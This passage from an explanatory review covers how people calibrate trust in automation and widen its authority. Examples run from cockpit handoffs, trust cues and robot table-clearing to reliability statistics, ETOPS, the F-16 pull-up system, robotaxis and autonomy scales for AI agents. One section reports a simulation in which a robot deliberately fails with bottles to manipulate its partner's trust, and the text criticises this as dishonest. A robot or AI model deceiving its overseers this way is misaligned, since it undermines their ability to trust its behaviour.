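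Experiments give some support to each side. Inagaki describes a 1991 experiment in which people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose whether to automate a tracking task than when it was always manual or always automatic. But in 1994, Harris and colleagues found that letting people choose might be less beneficial when their workload could change abruptly. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found in 1993 that tired people were less likely to switch automation on, even when they were supposed to use it. People may also choose badly when they aren't tired. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), operators performed better at a level of automation the researchers assigned than when they chose for themselves.

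The system can also propose a change and let the operator decide. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared this "voluntary" handoff with a "forced" one, in which the system takes over a task by itself. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four simulated cockpit tasks at once under both arrangements. They used two displays, one that explained what the automation was doing and why, and one that revealed much less.

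Aviators understood the situation better with voluntary handoffs, though their workload was not significantly lower. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the explanatory display raised workload and reduced understanding, perhaps because it was one more thing to read. Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs and sparse displays by default, with explanations available on demand.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that voluntary handoffs improved trust. Aviators' ratings of the automation and their use of it did not differ significantly between the two kinds of handoff. The clearest difference was that aviators spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. The researchers count this as trust, but it could equally be complacency. To tell which, they would need to know whether the aviators still looked often enough to catch a failure.

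A hybrid may combine the advantages of both approaches. In *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, the system changed its level of automation by default, and operators could overrule it when they felt the need and had time. This hybrid improved performance in simulated robotic-arm tasks compared with fixed, purely adaptive and purely adaptable schemes. It is also consistent with the take-off analysis, because an override helps only when the operator has time to use it.

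### Surprises and noisy estimates

An operator who doesn't expect a change of authority may work against it. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya accidentally selected a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the nose down without properly cancelling the mode. The autopilot, which had authority over the same controls as the pilot, countered with a stronger command to climb. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

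Less dramatic misunderstandings can also be dangerous. Inagaki imagines a car using cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, when another car cuts in between them. If the driver wrongly assumes that the system has detected the second car, neither will brake. The system could avoid this by telling the driver which car it is following, but constantly sharing plans and intentions takes up attention. A system that predicts what its operator will do creates less work, but it can surprise the operator in new ways when it predicts wrongly.

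Adaptive systems can also switch tasks between operator and machine too often. Suppose a system takes over a task when the operator's workload exceeds 70 on some scale, and gives it back when workload falls below 70. An operator at 80 gets help and drops to 55, so the system returns the task, and workload goes back up to 80. This could repeat indefinitely. Setting the thresholds apart, say at 75 and 50, would stop this cycle. In 1995 Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

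All of this depends on the system being able to estimate workload. Physiological signals vary between people and with the task, and Vogl and colleagues regard turning them into decisions about automation as technically infeasible for now. They instead used a computer model that assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of tasks. The model could also calculate workload five seconds ahead because it had access to the simulation's script. Real cockpits have no script, so the experiment provides better evidence about how to hand over a task than about when to do it.

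Estimates of trust have the same weakness. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that the meaning of physiological measures depends heavily on the task. A system could instead infer trust from behaviour, which is a poor guide to it, or repeatedly interrupt people to ask.

### Warning people who rely too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, avoid measuring trust by inferring what they need from people's choices. Their method uses four quantities:

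- A, the chance that the machine will do the task correctly
- M, the chance that the person will
- T, the person's estimate of A
- C, the person's estimate of M

They define overtrust as T > C while M > A, meaning that the person thinks the machine is better at the task but would actually do it better by hand. Distrust is the reverse, T < C while M < A. The system cannot observe T or C, but it infers that T > C if the person hands over the task and that T < C if the person does it by hand. It then needs to know only whether M or A is greater.

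This definition is narrower than the usual one. Someone who believes an 85% reliable machine is perfect overtrusts it in the ordinary sense. But if that person would be right only 75% of the time working alone, the method detects no overtrust, and it doesn't need to, because handing over the task is still the right choice.

Okamura and Yamada tested the method online with a simulated drone that photographed roads. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone look for potholes or examined the photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. During the storm, a cue appeared if a participant chose the drone and had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Of the 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints to be included.

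| Cue | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People who got no cue mostly kept using the drone, even though they could see the storm and the falling reliability figure. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", led to much more manual inspection in the storm, and it was the only cue that produced a significant increase over no cue. People who received it also became significantly better at telling potholes from clean road, on a measure that corrects for a tendency to favor one answer.

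The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the improvement with the written message is probably real. People inspecting by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time, and the drone was right 50% of the time. If people did 63% of inspections by hand and relied on the drone for the other 37%, their overall accuracy should be about 73%, close to the 72% observed with the message. The same calculation gives 58% for people without a cue, who scored 60%.

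It is less clear that the message corrected anyone's trust, since participants may just have obeyed it. The storm lasted until the end, so the experiment could not show whether they would have gone back to the drone once the weather cleared, as people with calibrated trust should. Okamura and Yamada also tested only overtrust.

The researchers had programmed the drone's reliability and knew that people would do better in the storm, an advantage few real systems would have. A real drone would have to estimate both. If its estimates were accurate, it could also refuse to inspect in bad weather, which would change its authority instead of giving the person a cue. A cue makes more sense when the estimates are uncertain or the person may have other reasons for the choice.

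One such reason is to save time. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying M by a factor that represents how willing the person is to do the task by hand. If someone is right 80% of the time but has other work to do, a factor of 0.8 lowers M to 64%, and the system would no longer warn them against using a machine that is right 70% of the time. Somebody has to choose the factor, and an employer in a hurry might choose a low one.

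A later method, Pred-RC, predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue, and uses the prediction to decide whether to show one. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC as part of a shift away from constantly displaying confidence information, which can add to people's workload.

### Robots that plan around trust

A cue responds to trust that is already too high or too low. A robot could instead choose its actions partly by how they will affect trust. In 2015 Xu and Dudek proposed a model for inferring a person's trust in a robot while it works. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used such an estimate to plan the robot's next actions.

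The robot clears a table with a human partner, who can let it pick up an object or pick it up themselves. The team's reward depends on the object.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Chance of success needed to justify letting the robot try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 | Over 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | Over 75% |

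The last column follows from the rewards. If the robot succeeds with probability p, letting it move the glass has an expected reward of 3p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A partner who thinks the robot succeeds 70% of the time should let it move the can but stop it from touching the glass.

The robot can't observe its partner's trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each trust level from 1 to 7. It updates these probabilities after the partner steps in or holds back, and again after the robot succeeds or fails. It then chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected total reward. This method is called a partially observable Markov decision process because part of the situation is hidden. Chen and colleagues estimated how trust changes and how it affects people's choices using data from 222 people who had watched videos of the robot online.

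The resulting plan moved the bottles first, to build trust, and left the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a plan that ignored trust and started with the glass, which offered the highest reward. In an online test with 201 people, partners of the trust-aware robot stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. With a real robot and 20 people, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly higher total rewards in both tests.

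These tests show that the order of tasks matters, but not that the robot needed to estimate trust. A robot that always started with the easy objects might have done just as well, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. Including trust in their model of people's choices also improved its fit to the data only slightly, even though it gave the model more adjustable parameters. Estimating trust should be more useful when partners differ widely or the robot meets situations nobody has planned for. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) extends the approach to robots that meet incidents along a route, where a partner with low trust may take over.

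### Repairing trust after an error

Trust repair means restoring trust that an error has damaged. It is desirable when the cause of the error has been fixed. An operator who still refuses to use the pump-diagnosis aid after engineers have replaced its aged sensor is ignoring good advice. But while the old sensor is still in place, a reassuring apology only encourages the operator to keep following bad advice.

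A good repair therefore gives the operator evidence about the cause, which an apology alone does not do. Kraus and colleagues' advance warning about white surfaces provided such evidence.

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, a study of recovery strategies, notes that people are unlikely to cooperate when the added risk outweighs the expected benefit. This suggests that letting a machine prove itself where another error would do little harm could also repair trust. Chen's robot had this chance to succeed with the bottles, because partners let it try them even when they had little trust in it.

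The evidence conflicts on whether early or late errors reduce trust more. Desai and colleagues found that early failures by a robot reduced trust much more than later ones. In Chen and colleagues' data, people with higher trust lost more of it after a failure, so a late failure would do more harm if trust had grown by then. Part of that larger loss may come from the rating scale, because someone at 6 out of 7 can drop five points and someone at 2 can drop only one.

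### Raising trust without deserving it

A system that can influence trust could also learn to raise it too far. Chen and colleagues explored this in a simulation without human participants, in which the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try to move the glass now gave an average reward of −7.8, so its partner should step in. They also let the robot fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3.

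The plan with the best expected reward began with the can, to test how much the partner trusted the robot. If the partner let it proceed, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the partner wary before it reached for the glass. A plan that aimed for the most trust went for the glass first, when the partner was most likely to step in and prevent a failure that would lower trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the average reward was −1.36 for the first plan and −1.65 for the second. More trust led to worse results, as one would expect when the robot is not reliable enough to justify it.

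Dropping bottles on purpose is an odd way to lower trust, but Chen and colleagues chose it partly because their robot arm could not speak. It also undermines their model's assumption that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. A partner who discovered the trick would have good reason to doubt everything else the robot did. A label saying that the robot often drops glasses would be a more honest way to lower trust.

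The plan that succeeded in the experiments with people has a subtler version of the same problem. Starting with the bottles was harmless because the robot could also handle the glass. A robot that handled bottles well but glasses badly could have built trust in the same way, and its partner would have learned nothing about its ability with glasses. Chen and colleagues represent trust as a single number for the whole robot, and acknowledge that separate values for different functions might be more accurate.

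Questionnaires may not expose the problem either. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asked users whether their trust matched what the system could do, but it had no data on how well the AI systems performed. Someone who trusts a system because it succeeded at easy tasks would probably answer yes. A designer who wants trust to be deserved would do better to count the errors people accept and the good results they reject, separately for bottles and for glasses.

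## How much operating record justifies more authority?

Machines with dangerous jobs rarely fail, so the case for giving them more authority often rests on a long run without a failure. Such a run proves less than it seems to, and regulators have usually wanted other evidence as well.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a machine fails in any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 1,000, a run of 1,000 successes still has a 37% chance of happening, so it cannot rule out that failure rate. By the usual convention, a run rules out only those rates that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is called the 95% upper bound, and it is the solution of

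(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100. A system would need 30 million landings without an accident to bring that bound down to one in ten million, the British target for automatic landing. The Trident fleet's roughly 50,000 landings could show only that the rate was below about one in 17,000. A single accident raises the bound after n landings from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the system would then need 47 million landings to meet the target.

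Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars was no higher, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

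Safe cars could easily fail this test. Over 275 million miles, cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths and have only a 5% chance of none. Cars ten times safer would still have at least one death about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a fatality rate like the human one to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could show that the cars cause no more injuries than human drivers do.

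### Why more testing rarely helps enough

Two papers from 1993 made the general case that testing alone cannot demonstrate extreme reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every ten billion hours on average. Testing one computer until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 at once would take 114 years to produce one failure.

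Fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the last of these would take about 340,000 years to find. Faster testing can make the task practical for a system that acts rarely, but not for flight controls, which must handle ten or more inputs a second. If each test took a tenth of a second, testing a system that handles one input a day would take just over a year.

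Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of lasting a billion more.

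Fixing bugs also brought diminishing returns in tests of one command and control system. The estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Bugs that show up often get fixed first, and those that remain are hard to find. A fix can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

Someone with good reasons to expect a program to be reliable can draw a stronger conclusion from the same test. But those reasons need evidence too, and Littlewood and Strigini found that there was usually little of it. For example, if a company's methods have produced a sufficiently reliable program ten times out of ten, the estimated chance that they will do so again is only 11 in 12.

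Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on the reliability anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They rejected some later writers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt was whether the simulator was realistic and whether the software that marked the answers was right.

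### What has to stay the same

The 3/n rule assumes that the system doesn't change, the trials are independent, and they represent the conditions the system will meet. Operating records often violate all three assumptions.

Software changes frequently. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for driverless cars, argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. That is right if the change could have affected anything, but discarding the whole record seems too strict when engineers have good reason to think the new version is no worse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe methods for carrying over part of the old evidence on that assumption. Engineers still have to justify the assumption, since even a small software change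 can be unsafe.

Representative conditions matter because a system's reliability depends on where it is used. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one setting from a record in another. A million miles on dry suburban roads are therefore weak evidence that a self-driving car will be reliable in a snowy city.

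Suppose a developer drives each of 3,000 routes 100 times without a failure, and the car's behaviour on a given route hardly varies. Treating all 300,000 trips as independent would put the bound at one failure in 100,000 trips. But the repeats add almost no information, so the true bound is closer to one in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much doubts about independence should weaken a claim based on tests without failures.

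A record can also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log that records only "failure" mixes the two. They show that an analysis of such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when it is meant to be cautious. Even with a detailed log, a safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to model what would have happened without it, including how other road users would have reacted.

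### Why early experience still counts

A clean record cannot show that a system is extremely reliable, but early operation can quickly expose a system that is much worse than its designers believed. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) gave a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% were wrongly certified and crash once in 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certificate is wrong.

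A bad model in this example has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 flights safely. If a new model completes them, the probability that it is bad drops from 10% to less than 0.1%, and the risk on its next flight drops to about one in 140,000. The 500 flights remove more than 99% of the risk, even though they provide almost no direct evidence for a rate of one in ten million. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a real case in which an assessment before service was badly wrong.

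This gives graduated autonomy a firmer basis. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how developers can introduce a system on a small scale and extend its use as safe operation accumulates, so that the risk at each stage stays acceptable. By the 1993 formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a mishap has a 90% chance of getting safely through the next 111, and each later stage can be a little longer with the same chance of success. But the system's chance of getting from 1,000 hours to 100,000 without a mishap is only 1%. Developers with no other evidence should therefore expect something to go wrong along the way, and starting small limits the harm if it does.

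### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

Aviation regulators have used an operating record in this way to decide how far from an airport a twin-engine airliner may fly. The decision is unusually well documented, though it concerns machinery rather than operators' trust. US rules had kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed otherwise, because they were considered less safe than aircraft with three or four engines. The FAA extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, 180 in 1988 and 207 in 2000, according to its 2003 rule proposal, *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes*.

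For approval, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* normally requires 250,000 hours of engine operation across the worldwide fleet with that combination of aircraft and engine. It also limits the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over 12 months. The last column of the table is a rough calculation for an eight-hour flight, assuming that engines fail independently and that every diversion takes the longest time allowed.

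| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Calculated chance of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | One in 12 million flights |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | One in 52 million flights |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | One in 114 million flights |

At the lowest rate, one of the two engines shuts down about once in 6,250 flights, close to the figure that Defense Daily gives. The other engine then has about a one in 18,000 chance of failing during a diversion of five and a half hours. Multiplying these probabilities gives the figure in the table. The shutdown rate enters the calculation twice, so halving it cuts the risk to a quarter. That is why regulators could permit much longer diversions while the calculated risk fell.

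To show a rate of one in 114 million directly, airlines would have to make more than 300 million flights without losing both engines. Shutdowns of a single engine are common enough to count. An engine that just met the 180-minute standard would shut down about five times in 250,000 hours. But with so few shutdowns, an engine with twice that shutdown rate would still have five or fewer about 7% of the time. The FAA therefore also requires manufacturers to investigate each shutdown and, where possible, correct its cause.

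Manufacturers can replace most or all of the service record with other evidence. They can apply for approval after 15,000 engine-hours, or before the aircraft enters service, if they test the engines and systems extensively and fly long diversions on one engine. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with American approval to fly routes up to 180 minutes, at single-engine speed, from a diversion airport. European authorities first allowed only 120 minutes and wanted a year of trouble-free operation before extending the limit.

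The multiplication works only if one engine's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. In April 2018 the FAA learned that this wasn't true of some Boeing 787s. Rolls-Royce had reported that after one engine failed, long use of the other at high thrust could make it fail too. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) restricted those aircraft, and AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) gives the new limit as 140 minutes, down from 330. A count of shutdowns in normal flight might never have revealed the problem, because an engine rarely runs that hard for that long unless the other has failed.

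### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

An aircraft can also take control from its pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious after a hard turn. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The computer continually predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a terrain map. Just before it would be too late to clear the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

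The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would have switched the system off if it interfered with low flying, and it would then have prevented no crashes. The system therefore waits until almost any pilot would already have pulled up, so it fails to prevent some crashes that an earlier intervention would have stopped. Pilots can override it.

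By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots and nearly as many aircraft. In 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft dived at supersonic speed until the system pulled it out of the dive. Nobody can repeat these flights without the system to compare the results, but an aircraft in a steep dive with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed.

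Ho, Lyons and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first years in service and published the results in 2017. Pilots generally trusted it, partly because they knew of colleagues it had saved, but they kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware. They also said that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation, which surprised the researchers. The display may have a drawback. It shows two chevrons closing on each other as an activation approaches, and the researchers thought this cue could change how pilots flew, since it shows them how close to the ground they can go.

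Few pilots are ever saved by the system, so most of their trust comes from other people's stories and from the absence of nuisance activations. The low nuisance rate over many ordinary flights is better evidence than a dozen saves that the system will rarely pull up when it shouldn't. The developers also needed less proof than they would for a full autopilot, because the computer takes over only for a few seconds in which the alternative is usually a crash.

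### Cars with and without a safety driver

Carmakers and regulators describe automated driving with a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. At levels 0 to 2, a person drives or continuously supervises, although the car may steer and brake. In Kalra and Paddock's summary of the upper three levels, a level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions but may ask a person to take over, a level 4 car needs no such help within its conditions, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. The levels describe what each car is designed to do and don't measure how well it does it.

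Developers usually test cars intended for level 4 with a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when necessary. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

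The Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little about complacency, a risk researchers had demonstrated in the laboratory 25 years earlier. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber relied on the safety driver to make an unproven system acceptable on public roads, but it had much less evidence about how well a lone driver would monitor the system. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

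A self-driving car's record with a safety driver doesn't directly show how safe it would be without one, because the driver prevented some crashes. Companies use simulations to estimate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. They also publish how far their cars travel between interventions, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) recommends using trends in that figure to plan development, not to assess safety. Interventions may become rarer because the car has improved or because drivers have become complacent.

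Waymo opened a ride service without safety drivers to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By 2025 it was also carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It had widened its cars' authority city by city, first with safety drivers and then without. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a safety driver to estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. The mileage was enough to show a large reduction in injuries, although the comparison depends on how well the human estimates match the roads and times of day Waymo's cars drove. The mileage was also about a fifth of the 275 million miles needed to assess deaths alone, and Waymo changed its software over the period studied.

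Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its authority much faster than it had gained it. In August 2023 a California regulator allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger and the company's initial failure to disclose the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Tesla's service in Austin, which began in June 2025, initially kept an employee in the front passenger seat.

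### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one airline pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone with more help from automation. Airliners cruise on autopilot for millions of hours a year with very few accidents, but almost all of those hours had two pilots in the cockpit. The record therefore shows how safe two pilots and an autopilot are together, and the proposal would change that system.

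In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the results of research it had commissioned on flights with one pilot at the controls. The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded that, with present cockpit designs, they could not adequately show such flights to be as safe as current flights with two. They were concerned that the lone pilot might become incapacitated, fall asleep, or make a mistake that nobody else would be there to catch. A pilot woken suddenly for an emergency may be groggy for some time, and a toilet break leaves the controls unattended. The agency decided to look first at how smarter cockpits could make two-pilot flights safer.

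Direct statistical proof that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two would be very hard to get. If two-pilot flights had one fatal accident in five million, airlines would have to complete 15 million flights with a lone pilot in cruise, without a fatal accident, to show a rate that low. They could instead follow the approach used for engines and count more common events, such as a pilot falling asleep or the automation handling a problem without help. The calculation would have to allow for the fact that these events aren't independent, since a tired pilot is more likely both to fall asleep and to mishandle an emergency.

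### Who can widen authority, and who can withdraw it

| Decision | Who can widen authority | Main evidence | Who can withdraw it | What has triggered a restriction or could do so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer routes for twin-engine airliners | Aviation regulator, for the aircraft and then for each airline | Engine shutdown rates, tests and corrected faults | Aviation regulator | A newly found fault or a poor reliability record |
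| Automatic pull-up in the F-16 | Air Force | Flight tests and few nuisance activations | Air Force, or the pilot in flight | Interference with normal flying |
| Robotaxis in California | Company, with permits from two state agencies | Test miles, crash records and simulations | Either agency, or the company | A serious crash or withheld information |
| One pilot at the controls in Europe | Aviation regulator | Not yet sufficient | Regulator has not granted it | Not applicable |

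Only the engine rules attach a number to the decision. An airline approved for diversions of up to 120 minutes must monitor its own engines and, under the Code of Federal Regulations, review its whole operation if shutdowns exceed 0.05 per 1,000 hours. For approvals above 120 minutes and up to 207, the threshold is 0.03. An airline that exceeds its threshold must look for common causes, but doesn't automatically lose its approval. That seems sensible for an airline with few engines, since one or two chance shutdowns could put it over the threshold. The most drastic cut in approved diversion time, for the 787, came from an engineering finding that no threshold covered.

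The F-16 pilot is the only person in these cases who can withdraw a machine's authority at once and without giving a reason. Robotaxi passengers can ask the car to stop but cannot drive it, and pedestrians have no say. Both groups depend on a regulator, which depends on what companies report. Rolls-Royce told the authorities about the weakness in its engines, and the FAA restricted the aircraft before that weakness had caused a crash. Cruise, by contrast, admitted in 2024 that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators about the dragging.

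## How much freedom do people give AI agents as they gain experience?

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, let it work without approval about twice as often as new users do, and they also interrupt it more often. The product, its users and their tasks were all changing while Anthropic collected the figures, so growing trust may not be the reason experienced users give it more freedom.

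### Scales of autonomy for AI agents

A coding agent such as Claude Code reads and edits files, runs commands and tests the results, under anything from constant supervision to none. Several researchers have adapted older scales of automation to describe that range. An early example is the scale in *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023). Its steps include tool, consultant, collaborator and expert (listed in Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). Morris and colleagues treated autonomy as a choice that developers make when they deploy a model.

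*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation to AI agents. It uses the term "principal" for the person or group an agent works for.

| Level | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Only what the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 | One automated task | Directly oversees the rest |
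| A.2 | A range of tasks | Stays ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees it outside those circumstances |
| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing |

They also rate an agent's efficacy (how much it can change and in what surroundings), how complex its goals are, and how general it is. An agent with little power over physical objects gets the same efficacy score as one with moderate power that acts only through people.

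*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role. Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery, and a developer uses an agent to fix the fault.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the developer does |
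|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Explains code or suggests a line when asked | Finds the fault, plans the repair and makes it |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does some of the steps, such as writing tests | Edits the plan, does the other steps and can take over the agent's |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and writes the repair, and asks how delivery charges should work | Answers questions and requests changes, but doesn't edit the code |
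| 4. Approver | Repairs and tests the code, then stops before updating the live shop | Approves or rejects the update |
| 5. Observer | Does all of this and updates the live shop | Monitors the agent and can shut it down |

The same agent, with the same tools, could work in all five ways. If it can do the whole repair but has to ask before every step, Feng and colleagues would call its autonomy low. It is harder to place on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, because their levels describe both what a system can do and how closely someone oversees it.

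### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and four colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil deal with this problem by using two scales in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). The first rates an agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on its authority. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether people could reverse the agent's actions and who would be accountable, and lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

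The permitted levels have informal names that describe the person's part: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. An agent at the third level carries out whole workflows under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or otherwise safeguarded. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that saves its changes to a repository, where developers can restore the earlier version. Control commands that an agent sends to a chemical process can't be reversed this way. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at the first three levels, although they rate advanced coding agents as capable of the fourth.

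Whether someone approved an action and whether it can be undone are different questions that are easy to confuse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds a separate scale for what an agent can affect, from text it is given to payments and official records. In the shop example, the developer can undo a change to the code but cannot make customers forget a wrong charge, whoever approved it.

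It is still hard to describe a whole agent with a single level, as critics of the ten-level scale had found with earlier machines. The developer might only observe while the agent reads files, but want to approve every command that affects the live shop. The roles can also be hard to use in a questionnaire. Developers in a pilot survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

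### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of what users actually do. The researchers used Claude Code's records, which cover whole sessions, to follow users as they gained experience. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies build their own agents. Each call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message, and the researchers could not link the calls into sessions. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the material and did not read it themselves.

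| Measure in Claude Code | Starting point | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% at around 10 sessions | About 9% among more experienced users |
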